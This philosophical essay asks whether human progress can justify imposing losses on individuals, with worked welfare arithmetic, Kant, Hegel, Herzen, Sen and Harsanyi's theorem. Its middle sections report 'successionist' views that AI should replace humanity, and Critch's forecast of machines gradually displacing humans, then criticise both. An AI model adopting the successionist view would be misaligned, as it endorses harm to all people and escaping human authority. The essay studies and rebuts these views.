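# Human progress and the individual: total welfare, individual interests and who decides about advanced AI

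## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Human progress means, roughly, lasting growth in humanity's knowledge, abilities and wealth. Moral philosophers, political philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether such growth can justify overriding the interests of the people who lose by it. An old example in economics is the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's duties on imported grain. The repeal helped everyone who bought bread and harmed the landowners. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, the English economist John Hicks (1939) observed that reforms had usually been made amid a clash of interests and without compensation, so that economic progress had accumulated "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name".

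Advanced AI raises the same dispute on a larger scale. The *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute cites predictions that AI will soon transform the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and lists human extinction among the risks. Such a change could benefit some people and harm others, and few people in either group will take part in the decision.

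### Value, justification and authority

People in this debate often confuse three questions. The question of value is whether progress can be good even if it is good for no one. For example, does knowing a deep theorem make the world better if nobody ever uses or enjoys it? The question of justification is whether gains to many people can justify losses to a few, and the question of authority is who may decide.

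How far a judgement about value settles what is justified depends on one's moral theory. *Justification and Legitimacy* (Simmons 1999) contrasts maximising theories, on which an act is justified only if it is the best one available, with theories on which an act is justified as long as it breaks no moral rule, even if a better one was available. For a maximiser, what is justified follows closely from what is valuable. In Simmons's example, someone pushes a drowning swimmer away from an overloaded lifeboat. The push is terrible for the swimmer, but a classical utilitarian counts it as justified if it produces the best result on balance. Someone who believes in moral rules that hold regardless of the total can agree that an outcome is good and still ask whether anyone was allowed to bring it about that way. Even a person who thinks progress is worth nothing apart from the lives it improves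 has to decide what is justified when it improves some lives and damages others.

The gap between justification and authority is wider. David Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the doctor's right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Although most people never consented to the government that rules them, Estlund thinks expertise can't take the place of consent, partly because other people may not accept that the supposed expert is one. He argues that a justification for coercing people has to be acceptable to them, though he sets aside objections from points of view that are crazy or vicious.

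Simmons finds the same gap in John Locke's theory of the state. An argument that limited government is better than none rebuts anarchism, but it does not show that a particular government has the right to rule particular people. For Locke, that right depends on whether those people agreed to be ruled by it. On that view, a state that took power purely by force would have no such right, however good its laws.

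Having the authority to make a decision also does not make the decision justified. Estlund's model is the jury. After a properly run trial, the jailer has a duty to hold the person the jury convicted, and everyone else has a duty not to take private revenge on the person it acquitted. Within limits, those duties hold even when the jury was wrong.

The separation is only partial, though. Estlund points out that a coin flip is perfectly fair to every citizen but would be a hopeless way to make binding law. He concludes that a procedure has authority partly because it tends to get things right. Simmons acknowledges that his position is a minority one, since most contemporary political philosophers use the same arguments to show both that a state is justified and that it has the right to rule.

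The distinction is immediately useful for discussing AI. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar asks separately what ends power serves, how its holders use it, and who has the right to hold it. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he applies the "who" question to AI laboratories, asking on what basis they consider themselves democratically authorised to pursue so disruptive a technology. A laboratory could be right that its product will do more good than harm without having that authorisation, and a parliament with the authority to decide could still choose badly.

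### One case and several rules

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-being* explains that welfare can be negative, as it is for someone in permanent and terrible agony. Philosophers usually discuss the welfare of individuals, but some have asked whether a group can have welfare of its own. If humanity as a whole can have welfare, progress might be good for humanity without being good for any human being.

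Aggregation means adding gains and losses across different people to reach one verdict. It requires a common scale, and Hicks doubted that economists had one. He compared people's preferences to an immense number of thermometers that all work on different principles. Getting a single temperature from them requires weighting the readings, and equal weights are only one possible choice. The case below avoids this problem by stipulating that a unit of welfare is the same amount for everyone. This is a big assumption, but it means any remaining disagreement is about morals, not measurement.

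Take a population of 1,000,000 people. A new technology gives 999,000 of them 1 unit of welfare each and costs the other 1,000 people 500 units each. Four simple tests give these results:

| Test | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 999,000 units gained, 500,000 units lost | Passes, with 499,000 to spare |
| Pareto improvement | Whether someone gains and nobody loses | Fails, because 1,000 people lose |
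| Compensation test | Whether the winners could repay the losers and still gain | Passes, at about 0.5 units from each winner |
| Largest single stake | A loss of 500 against a gain of 1 | Fails, by 500 to 1 |

The facts are the same in every row. Two people who agree on all of them can still disagree about whether to go ahead, and more data about the technology would not resolve their disagreement.

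A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Neither introducing the technology nor removing it would be a Pareto improvement, since 1,000 people would lose from the first change and 999,000 from the second. The test therefore ranks neither world above the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* notes that most public policies hurt somebody, so the Pareto principle can seldom be used to judge them. The principle gives the 1,000 a veto only if one adds a separate claim, that the existing state of affairs has a special standing and departures from it need everyone's agreement.

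Hicks and his fellow economist Nicholas Kaldor wanted a test that would cover more cases without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. A change passes Kaldor's version if the winners could compensate the losers afterward and still be better off than before. The technology passes because compensation would take 500,000 units, or about 0.5005 from each of the 999,000 winners, which leaves each of them with a gain of about 0.4995 units. A change passes Hicks's version if the losers could not have compensated the winners for giving it up. The technology passes this version too, because the winners would want 999,000 units and the losers would offer at most 500,000.

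The results above rest on the simplifying assumption that welfare can move from person to person without loss. Under that assumption, the compensation test always agrees with the sum, since the winners can cover the losses exactly when the gains are larger. In practice, as The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* stresses, compensation consists of money or goods, and nobody can hand over welfare directly. The test is less reliable with several goods and changing prices. The economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change can pass it and then, from the new situation, changing back can pass too. The test also tends to favour the rich, who can offer more money for what they want. It requires only that the winners could pay. Kaldor left it to politics whether they should, and if they don't, 1,000 people remain 500 units worse off.

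All four tests ignore how well off people were to begin with. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Derek Parfit (1991) gave the view its standard statement in *Equality or priority*. He distinguished it from a belief in equality for its own sake, which seems to imply that making the better off worse off is in some way good even when nobody gains. He began with a choice described by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a parent can give a greater benefit to one child or a smaller benefit to another child who is worse off. Utilitarians, as Parfit describes them, consider only the size of the benefits, while a prioritarian might help the worse-off child even though the benefit is smaller.

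A prioritarian needs to know how well off people are at the start to judge the technology. Suppose everyone starts at 600 units and the losers fall to 100. One way to give priority to the worse off is to add up the square roots of people's welfare, which makes each further unit count for less. The gains are then about 20,400 and the losses about 14,500, so the technology passes. With logarithms, which give stronger priority to the worse off, the gains are about 1,660 and the losses about 1,790, so it fails. Prioritarians can therefore reach different verdicts on this case, depending on how much priority they give. The verdict also depends on how well off the losers are. If the 1,000 losers start at 10,000 units while everyone else starts at 600, their losses shrink to about 51 on the logarithmic scale, and the technology passes easily. The maximin rule gives absolute priority to whoever is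 worst off. When everyone starts at 600, it rules out the technology however many people gain, because the welfare of the worst off drops from 600 to 100.

Population size complicates the comparison further. On a person-affecting view, how existing people fare matters, not how many people will exist. On an impersonal view, outcomes can be better or worse even if nobody is better or worse off, so possible future people count. The two views agree about the million as long as nothing else changes. But suppose the technology also prevents 100,000 future people from existing, each of whom would have had a life worth 50 units. On a person-affecting view that adds up welfare, the result is still a gain of 499,000. On an impersonal view that adds up welfare, the missing lives subtract 5,000,000, leaving a loss of 4,501,000. The Global Priorities Institute says that person-affecting views, along with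 views that reject or restrict aggregation, are the most likely to play down effects on the distant future. For a technology with a chance of ending humanity, this disagreement could easily matter more than anything in the table.

The arithmetic is not relevant to who may decide. Whoever can release the technology can take 500 units from each of 1,000 people, which is already a form of power over them. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, measures such power by how strongly it affects each person, how much of that person's life it reaches, and how many people are subject to it. The power could be large by all three measures even if the release were acceptable under every rule in this section.

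### How the main positions judge the case

People who value progress in itself will say that the figures omit anything the technology adds to what humanity knows or can do. For them, this counts in its favour on top of the 499,000 units, and would count even if the units came to zero. Defenders of the greatest total welfare will accept the technology as described, but will also want to count its effects on future people. Those who argue from the interests of everyone now alive can accept it too if they add those interests together, and the missing 100,000 would not change their minds.

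Defenders of rights will first ask how the 1,000 come to lose. They might lose customers to a better product or lose their health to its fumes. Each loses 500 units either way, but on most accounts of rights only the harm to their health wrongs them, and a larger total does not excuse that wrong. Those who think a policy must be justifiable to each person will compare one person's loss of 500 with another's gain of 1 and reject the policy, at least if they judge by how people end up. They disagree among themselves about cases where nobody can tell in advance who the 1,000 will be and everyone runs the same risk, so that each of the million has an expected gain of 0.499 units.

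## Whether progress can be good apart from the lives of individuals

People usually explain why progress is good by mentioning longer lives, less pain or more interesting work, all of which are good for somebody. A smaller number of thinkers have made the stronger claim that humanity's growth in knowledge and ability is worth something in itself. If they are right, progress could be good even if the people who made sacrifices for it never benefited, and perhaps even if nobody did.

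### Kant and Hegel on the purpose of history

The classic argument comes from Kant's 1784 essay *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*. Kant assumes that nature does nothing in vain, so any capacity a creature has must be meant to develop fully. Reason develops slowly, through trial, practice and teaching, and one person does not live long enough to develop it fully. Kant infers that only the species can do so, over a very long series of generations that each pass on what they have learned.

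Kant writes that in this process nature seems to have aimed more at man's "rational self-esteem than at his well-being". He thinks human talents would have stayed hidden in a life of perfect harmony, and that it takes vanity, greed and the desire to rule to bring them out. A year later he reviewed a book by his former student J. G. Herder, who put more weight on happiness. Kant asked him to imagine the contented people of Tahiti living undisturbed for thousands of centuries. He then asked why they should exist at all, and whether happy sheep and cattle on the island would have done just as well.

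Kant calls it "strange" that earlier generations should labour on a building that only the last generation will live in. *Kant's Theory of Progress* (McCloughan, 2003) lists this "chronological unfairness" among the main objections to his theory. Kant replies that the arrangement is puzzling but necessary, because each rational being dies while the species continues. That explains why the gains come late, but not why the arrangement is fair to the people who came early. His reply also assumes that human capacities exist for a purpose, which few biologists since Darwin would accept. Without that assumption, all that remains of it is the fact that knowledge accumulates and later people inherit it.

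The American philosopher John Rawls thought the complaint of unfairness was misplaced. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he points out that earlier people can benefit later people but not the other way round. Nobody can change this, so he considers it neither just nor unjust. He thinks a society can be unjust, however, in how much it makes one generation save for the next. His argument seems right about ancestors who were getting on with their lives, and Kant himself says that they built "unintentionally". The argument is less reassuring when one group of living people decides what another group will give up.

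Kant did not think people may use each other the way nature uses them. His *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) forbids treating anyone merely as a means. According to VoegelinView's *Kant's Teaching of Historical Progress and Its Cosmopolitan Goal*, he wanted children to learn to take pleasure in the world's progress even when it brings no advantage to them or their country. But that is an attitude for people to take towards their own losses, and it does not permit anyone to impose losses on others.

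G. W. F. Hegel was more willing to excuse the people who do the damage. His lectures on the philosophy of history, which his students published in 1837 after his death, describe history as the process by which spirit becomes conscious of its own freedom. He called history a slaughter-bench for the happiness of peoples and described its happy periods as blank pages. He thought that great men such as Caesar advance the process while pursuing their own ambitions, and that they inevitably crush many innocent people on the way. He considered ordinary moral criticism of these men irrelevant.

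Even Hegel does not fully separate progress from individuals. The freedom he has in mind belongs to people, and he describes a development from societies in which one person is free to societies in which everyone is. He also says that individuals are ends in themselves in their moral and religious lives. And he thought that philosophy understands an age only when it is ending, so his theory is a poor guide for anyone planning a sacrifice, because nobody can tell at the time whether it will serve the progress of freedom.

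### The value of achievement

A person can value achievement without believing that history has a purpose. Perfectionism is the view that excellence in things like knowledge and art is good in itself, whether or not anyone enjoys it. In *The Fragmentation of Value*, Thomas Nagel lists perfectionist ends, such as scientific discovery and artistic creation, as a separate kind of value alongside rights, obligations and total benefit. He observes that people think a fundamental advance in mathematics or cosmology matters even if it has no practical use and very few people will ever understand it.

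Two imagined histories show why this view is appealing. In one, people discover relativity and write great novels, while in the other they get exactly as much pleasure from a harmless drug and discover nothing. Many people would say the first history is better, so pleasure can't be the only thing they value.

But this does not show that progress is good apart from people's lives. On some theories of welfare, understanding the universe makes a person's life go better even if it adds no pleasure, so the first history is better because it is better for the people in it. Some perfectionists hold a similar view. In *Perfectionism* (1993), Thomas Hurka describes the good life as one that develops the capacities central to human nature. This places the value in people's lives, even if he does not call it welfare. A perfectionist who wants to separate progress from individuals altogether has to say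 that an achievement would have value outside anyone's life.

### AI as humanity's successor

Some people in the AI industry accept something close to that conclusion. They would let AI carry on humanity's progress after humanity is gone, a view called successionism. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. The organiser, Dan Faggella, told a former congressman who wanted AI to remain a tool that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

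Richard Sutton defends this view. He won the Turing Award and helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. In the slides for his talk *Creating Human-level AI*, Sutton places AI at the end of a timeline that runs from the Big Bang through the origin of life, language and the industrial revolution. He writes that "conventional humans will be less important" and advises the audience to lose its "sense of entitlement". In the abstract of a later talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and wants people to embrace it with courage and pride.

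In a 2015 talk quoted in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Sutton supposed that AI kills everyone and asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. On another occasion, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he said that human extinction would be OK if humans were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. He doesn't say there what would make one universe better than another.

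Some of his reasons are not about progress. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes him arguing, out of concern for the AIs themselves, that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves. He also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". In the same conversation he called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, which applies equally to someone who insists on a future without humans.

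Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote online as Beff Jezos, is a founder of effective accelerationism, a movement to advance technology as fast as possible. AI Frontiers quotes him as writing that for anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe, "staying perpetually anchored to the human form" is counterproductive. He has also said that people should follow the "will of the universe". The biologist T. H. Huxley answered an earlier form of this idea in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. Huxley argued that evolution favours whatever survives, and that ethical progress means resisting that process instead of imitating it. His objection also applies to Sutton's timeline, because even if AI is bound to come next, it might still be a disaster.

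The evidence about Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is weaker because it is secondhand. Jacobin reports that he called efforts to protect humanity from AI "speciesist", meaning biased in favour of one's own species. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard Page argue about this with Elon Musk at a party, gives a fuller account in *Life 3.0* (2017). In Tegmark's summary, Page thought digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free.

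It is hard to say how common these views are. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Andrew Critch (2024) guesses, based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, feel okay about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. AI Frontiers attributes to him the more specific guesses that about 5% of AI professionals would accept extinction because they think AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10% because they think it will be morally superior. If those groups don't overlap, they add up to 15%, which exceeds his own range. These figures are one researcher's impressions of the people he happened to talk to, not survey results.

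Critch's numbers also cover many attitudes besides a love of progress, including selfishness, short-sightedness, hatred of humanity and romantic attachment to an AI. Someone who would risk extinction to get rich need not have any view about whether knowledge is good in itself.

The label "successionism" may also leave people out. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that many in Silicon Valley who reject successionism still want a posthuman species to take over, as long as it consists of transformed human beings. They hope to merge with machines or upload their minds. The difference matters because uploading might be good for a person who could survive it, whereas being replaced by an AI is good for the AI at most.

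### Progress as the improvement of people's lives

On the opposing view, progress is just the improvement of people's lives, and a discovery is progress only insofar as it contributes to that. Herder was one of the first critics to push in this direction. In a 1774 essay that McCloughan discusses, he argued that each society has its own standards of virtue and happiness and can live up to them. He thought that treating earlier peoples as unfinished versions of modern Europeans was writing novels instead of history. This weakens Kant's picture of a single building, because some of the people it treats as labourers may already have been living well by their own standards.

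The Russian writer Alexander Herzen rejected the idea that progress can be good apart from the lives of individuals. He wrote *From the Other Shore* around the European revolutions of 1848. He saw their failure in Paris, and it left him suspicious of anyone who promised a glorious future. "If progress is the end, for whom are we working?" he asks. He compares the living to galley slaves dragging a barge of treasure that they will never see opened. He calls an infinitely distant goal a trap, and says a proper goal should at least provide "the laborer's wage, or pleasure in the work done". He also denies that early stages exist for the sake of later ones. Growing up is not the purpose of childhood, he argues, and if the last stage of a process were always its purpose, the purpose of life would be death.

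Isaiah Berlin, the British historian of ideas, did much to make Herzen known in English and built on his argument. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he blames much of the killing in the name of progress and future happiness on the belief in a final solution, in which all true values fit together. He doubts that this is possible, because liberty, equality and other real values conflict. In a later essay, *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he responds to the saying that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs by arguing that the sacrifices are certain, but the future they are meant to bring about may never arrive.

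Herzen's argument is strong against staking lives on a distant utopia, but weaker against progress that arrives. Vaccination eliminated smallpox, and billions of people have benefited from sewers that earlier workers had to dig. A critic can agree that the revolutionaries Herzen wrote about sacrificed people without achieving what they promised, and still think that other sacrifices have brought real benefits. These examples leave intact his demand that people get something for their work while they are alive, or at least choose to do it without reward.

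The economist Amartya Sen offers a more constructive version of the view in *Development as Freedom* (1999), which defines development as the expansion of the real freedoms that people enjoy, such as being able to avoid an early death, read, or take part in politics. Income and technology matter because they help people gain these freedoms, but they are an unreliable guide to whether people have them. Sen points out that African American men had a lower chance of reaching old age than men in China or the Indian state of Kerala, who were far poorer.

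Sen's theory also affects how a society may pursue progress. For him freedom is both the goal of development and the main way of achieving it, so a government that silences its critics to speed up growth has already sacrificed part of development itself. If growth threatens a traditional way of life, he says, the people who live that way should help decide whether to give it up. They may well decide to do so, so he isn't defending tradition for its own sake.

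Catholic social teaching reaches a similar conclusion from religious premises. In *Populorum progressio* (1967), Pope Paul VI taught that authentic development requires more than economic growth. It must promote the good of every person and of the whole person, including the spiritual side. He also wrote that people inherit from earlier generations and therefore have duties to later ones. This answers Kant's puzzle differently, because those who work for later generations have also benefited from the work of earlier ones.

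The Vatican applied this teaching to AI in *Antiqua et nova* (January 2025), a note from its offices for doctrine and for culture. The note says that not every technological advance is genuine human progress, and it makes human dignity the standard for judging new technologies. It also says that a person's dignity does not depend on intelligence or achievement. A successionist who thinks smarter beings deserve to inherit the world would have to reject that claim. Pope Leo XIV has since devoted an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter, to protecting the human person in the time of AI. According to the Vatican's notice of the *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers.

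### A world with no one in it

Suppose every conscious being dies painlessly, and all the world's libraries, laboratories and museums survive in perfect condition. Nobody will ever visit them. Is this world any better than one where these buildings burned down?

The philosopher G. E. Moore tried a similar test in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He imagined two worlds that no one could ever see, one beautiful and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. Yet he also thought that beauty nobody is aware of has very little value compared with the enjoyment of it. By *Ethics* (1912), he had concluded that nothing is good in itself unless it involves some consciousness. W. D. Ross counted knowledge, virtue and pleasure as good in themselves, but in *The Right and the Good* (1930) he too could find nothing good in a universe without minds.

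Two philosophers who were very willing to value things other than happiness did not, in the end, value the empty world. A defender of separation can still insist that it has some value. One difficulty is whether it contains any knowledge. Karl Popper argued that it would, because a book holds objective knowledge even if nobody reads it. But his claim was about what knowledge is, and someone can accept it and still see no point in a book that nobody will ever read.

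The view that all value depends on individuals also faces a difficult case, a variation on one that the Australian philosopher Richard Routley used in 1973 to defend the value of nature. In this version, the last person alive burns down the libraries for fun just before dying. The fire harms no living person, yet most people would probably think it wrong. Those who hold the view could answer that the fire wrongs the dead, who wanted their work to last, or that it shows contempt for what they did. Both answers trace the wrong back to people, but they may not fully explain why the fire seems wrong.

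Catholic teaching also allows that a world without people could have value. Pope Francis wrote in *Laudato si'* (2015) that other living creatures have value of their own in God's eyes. A Catholic can therefore see good in a forest without people but deny that a library without people is human progress.

The test becomes more relevant to AI if machines remain after humans are gone. Critch distinguishes a machine economy of mining, utilities, manufacturing and freight from a human economy of healthcare, education and entertainment. He puts the chance that the machine economy gradually displaces the human one and causes human extinction at 50%, which is a personal and very pessimistic forecast. If it came true and the machines went on proving theorems without feeling anything, progress would be faster than ever by any measure of output or discovery. Someone who values achievement alone would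 have to call this a success, while someone who thinks consciousness is necessary for value would see nothing good in it.

Early notes on the principles of effective accelerationism, which Verdon co-wrote, dismiss the worry about unconscious machines by predicting that conscious intelligence will outcompete them. There is little evidence for that prediction. Anyone who finds it reassuring presumably thinks that progress without consciousness would be a loss.

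If the machines were conscious, the world would not be empty, and the test would no longer separate progress from individual lives. The disagreement would then be about whose lives count and whether new lives can make up for the loss of existing ones. Some people want to replace humans with happier AIs, but their argument is that this would increase total welfare, not that progress is good for its own sake.

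A thought experiment by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler makes it somewhat less appealing to think that achievement has value apart from people's lives. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to suppose that they will live out their natural lives, but that everyone else will die thirty days after their own deaths. He thinks many people would lose interest in projects such as cancer research or long-term scholarship, because the value of much of what people do now depends on others living later. If so, Kant's labourers were not working only for the benefit of strangers, because later generations also gave them a reason to build. It would be odd to care about the project in this way and not mind whether anyone was there to continue it.

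### Whether valuing achievement justifies imposing its costs

Even if knowledge has some value apart from anyone's life, that value still has to be weighed against what people lose. In the example of a population of 1,000,000, 1,000 people each lost 500 units of welfare because of a technology. If that technology benefited nobody and only produced knowledge, a maximiser would have to decide whether the knowledge was worth more than 500,000 units. The claim that knowledge is good in itself doesn't establish how much it is worth. If knowledge is worth an enormous amount, it will justify nearly any sacrifice. If Moore was right about how little unseen beauty is worth, and the same is true of knowledge, its value will affect the decision only when people's interests are almost evenly balanced.

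Rawls argues that the first answer can lead to a defence of slavery. If the achievements of the ancient Greeks in philosophy, science and art were valuable enough, and slavery was necessary for them, a strict perfectionist would have to say that they justified it. Rawls thinks people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it would refuse to risk their liberty for this, because they would have no agreed standard of excellence and might be the ones who lost it. He accepts people pursuing excellence in voluntary associations, but rejects using state power to make others support it because it is excellent.

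A perfectionist can avoid Rawls's conclusion by accepting limits on how people may be treated. Someone can believe both that the Greek achievements were magnificent and that no one had the right to enslave people for them. Hans Jonas went further and described progress as an optional goal.

G. A. Cohen argues in *Rescuing Conservatism* that people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with somewhat more valuable ones. Few people would trade a painting they love for a slightly better one. By the same argument, even if an AI achieved more than humanity, that would not automatically give anyone a reason to want humanity replaced. Cohen allows that a large enough gain could outweigh the reason to preserve, so a successionist could reply that the gain from replacing humanity would be vast. To support that reply, a successionist would need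 a way to compare human lives with an AI's discoveries, and neither Sutton nor Verdon has provided one.

Sutton's condition that change be voluntary creates a further problem for successionism. Under that condition, people who don't want an AI to replace them can refuse, so extinction would need the agreement of everyone alive. He also says in his slides that advanced AI probably can't be resisted, forbidden or controlled. If that is true, most people will never have the choice he told Patel they should have.

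## The case for the greatest total welfare

Utilitarians think knowledge and technology matter only through their effects on welfare, so they have no need to weigh discoveries against lives. They argue that if everyone's welfare matters equally, saving two people from a harm does more good than saving one, and someone who sees no difference is giving the second person no weight.

It is a bigger step to say that many small benefits can outweigh one person's serious loss, because that requires adding welfare across people. The classical utilitarians did little to defend this. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that Jeremy Bentham simply told his readers to add up the good and bad tendencies of an act over everyone it affects. John Stuart Mill wrote that each person's happiness is a good to that person,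 and that the general happiness is therefore a good to everyone taken together, but he didn't explain why happiness should be combined by adding it.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for the greatest total welfare in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His theorem starts from three conditions, none of which involves adding people's welfare together.

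The first condition is that each person ranks risky prospects in line with expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. One can then give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that a gamble's value is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The second is that the ranking of prospects for society as a whole follows the same theory. The third is a version of the Pareto principle: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

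Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain the proof with fruit in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana has a utility of 1 for each of them and a coconut has a utility of 0. Suppose Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. An apple then has a utility of 0.6 for her. Suppose a strawberry, measured the same way, has a utility of 0.8 for Bob. On the social scale, bananas for both count as 1 and coconuts for both count as 0.

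Suppose a coin toss decides each of two lotteries. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In both lotteries, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither person has a reason to prefer one lottery to the other, so by the third condition the two are equally good overall.

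The second condition then requires that half the social value of giving Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry together equal half the value of Ann's apple alone plus half the value of Bob's strawberry alone. Doubling both sides, the value of the joint outcome is the sum of the values of the separate ones. If a banana for Ann alone is worth 0.5 on the social scale, her apple alone is worth 0.6 of that, or 0.3. If a banana for Bob alone is also worth 0.5, his strawberry alone is worth 0.4, and the two together are worth 0.7.

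The same reasoning works for any number of people. Social value has to be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

social value = (Ann's weight × Ann's utility) + (Bob's weight × Bob's utility) + …

The theorem does not determine the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make them equal by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare.

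### Fair lotteries

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the second condition leaves no room for fairness. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, describe his example. A government has one indivisible good, and two people, A and B, have equal claims to it. It can give the good to A outright or toss a coin. If it is equally good for A or B to have it, expected utility theory implies that the coin toss is only as good as giving it to A. Many people think the toss is better, because it gives B a chance.

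Courts have taken a similar view. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said that the victims should have been chosen by lottery, because that was the fairest method and guarded against "partiality and oppression".

Harsanyi replied that people's circumstances were already the result of a "great biological lottery", and he asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be any fairer. Critics of lotteries also ask why the government should stop at one toss. If fairness required a toss before A won, it seems to require another afterwards, and so on forever. Epstein and Segal answer that B has now had a fair chance, so the two claims are no longer equal.

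They also prove an alternative theorem that weakens the second condition and favours the coin toss. In one version for two people, society multiplies their expected utilities instead of adding them. If the winner ends up with 2 and the loser with 1, giving the good to A outright scores 2 × 1 = 2, while the toss scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The sum is 3 in both cases. A utilitarian who wants to keep adding utilities can instead count unfair treatment as a harm to B, which makes giving the good to A outright worse than the same result after a toss.

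Diamond's objection is persuasive, but it gives limited help to people harmed by progress. It supports spreading the risk of loss fairly, but Epstein and Segal's formula still lets large enough gains to some people make up for losses to others.

### Whether the theorem's utilities measure welfare

Amartya Sen doubted that Harsanyi's theorem had anything to do with utilitarianism. Harsanyi's utilities describe how to rank gambles, and Sen saw no reason to assume that they also measure how well off people are. Suppose utility is the square root of welfare, and two people have 10 units of welfare between them. Their total utility is about 4.5 if they have 5 units each, but about 3.2 if one has all 10. Ranking outcomes by total utility is then prioritarian, because a unit of welfare counts for more when it goes to someone worse off, and it still satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions.

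In the earlier example of a million people who all start at 600 units, the new technology passed on the square-root scale but failed on the logarithmic one. Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with both results.

But the theorem does limit how people can combine their views. Suppose a person at 600 units has a 999 in 1,000 chance of gaining 1 unit and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 500. This gamble is good for that person on the square-root scale but bad on the logarithmic scale. Someone who thinks the gamble is good for each person who takes it, but rejects the technology because of what happens to the losers, has to give up either impartiality or one of Harsanyi's conditions. Most people probably hold such a combination of views, so the theorem is a challenge to them even if Sen is right.

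In a reply that Greaves quotes, Harsanyi accused Sen of an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation", since Sen would choose policies as a utilitarian does but refuse to call the numbers welfare. Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but that the point had little substance. She argues that before decision theory, nobody had settled what it means for one gain in welfare to be exactly twice another, just as calling one box twice the size of another is unclear until we say whether "size" means length or volume. Harsanyi's utilities supply one precise meaning, and if "welfare" means that, the theorem does support utilitarianism.

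Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept that Sen found a gap and consider closing it by adding the premise that people's good is neutral about risks to welfare. On this premise, a good life for certain is no better for someone than an even chance of a life twice as good or one worth nothing. They admit that this looks implausible at first, but argue that the theorem, together with impartiality, already requires one attitude to risk for everybody, and that neutrality is the least arbitrary choice. This defence seems weak, since a moderate dislike of risk could also be the same for everyone.

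Greaves's defence is stronger, but it makes the conclusion less informative. Someone who thinks falling from 600 to 100 is a catastrophe can set the scale so that the fall counts as a catastrophic loss, and still be a utilitarian in her sense.

### People who do not yet exist

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population, so it does not show whether creating more people is good. Some of its admirers have nonetheless used it to argue about that question. In *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of two leading effective altruist organisations, argues that a morality focused on others leads naturally towards utilitarianism. He thinks it may support controversial views, including that the highest moral calling might be to maximise the number of people who will ever exist.

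In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Derek Parfit (2017) imagines that people discover how to live for a thousand years, but only by becoming unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and when they die human history ends. This is worse for nobody, because descendants who never exist can't miss anything. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, this one isn't worse. Parfit thinks it would probably be very much worse, given what people could achieve over the next million or billion years.

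Parfit argues against the opposing principle with a smaller case. If Clare conceives a child now, the child will have a disease that is fatal at 40. If she waits two months, she will have a different child who will live to 80. Most people think she should wait. Yet if she conceives now, she does not make things worse for that child, who has a life worth living and would otherwise never have existed. He called this the non-identity problem.

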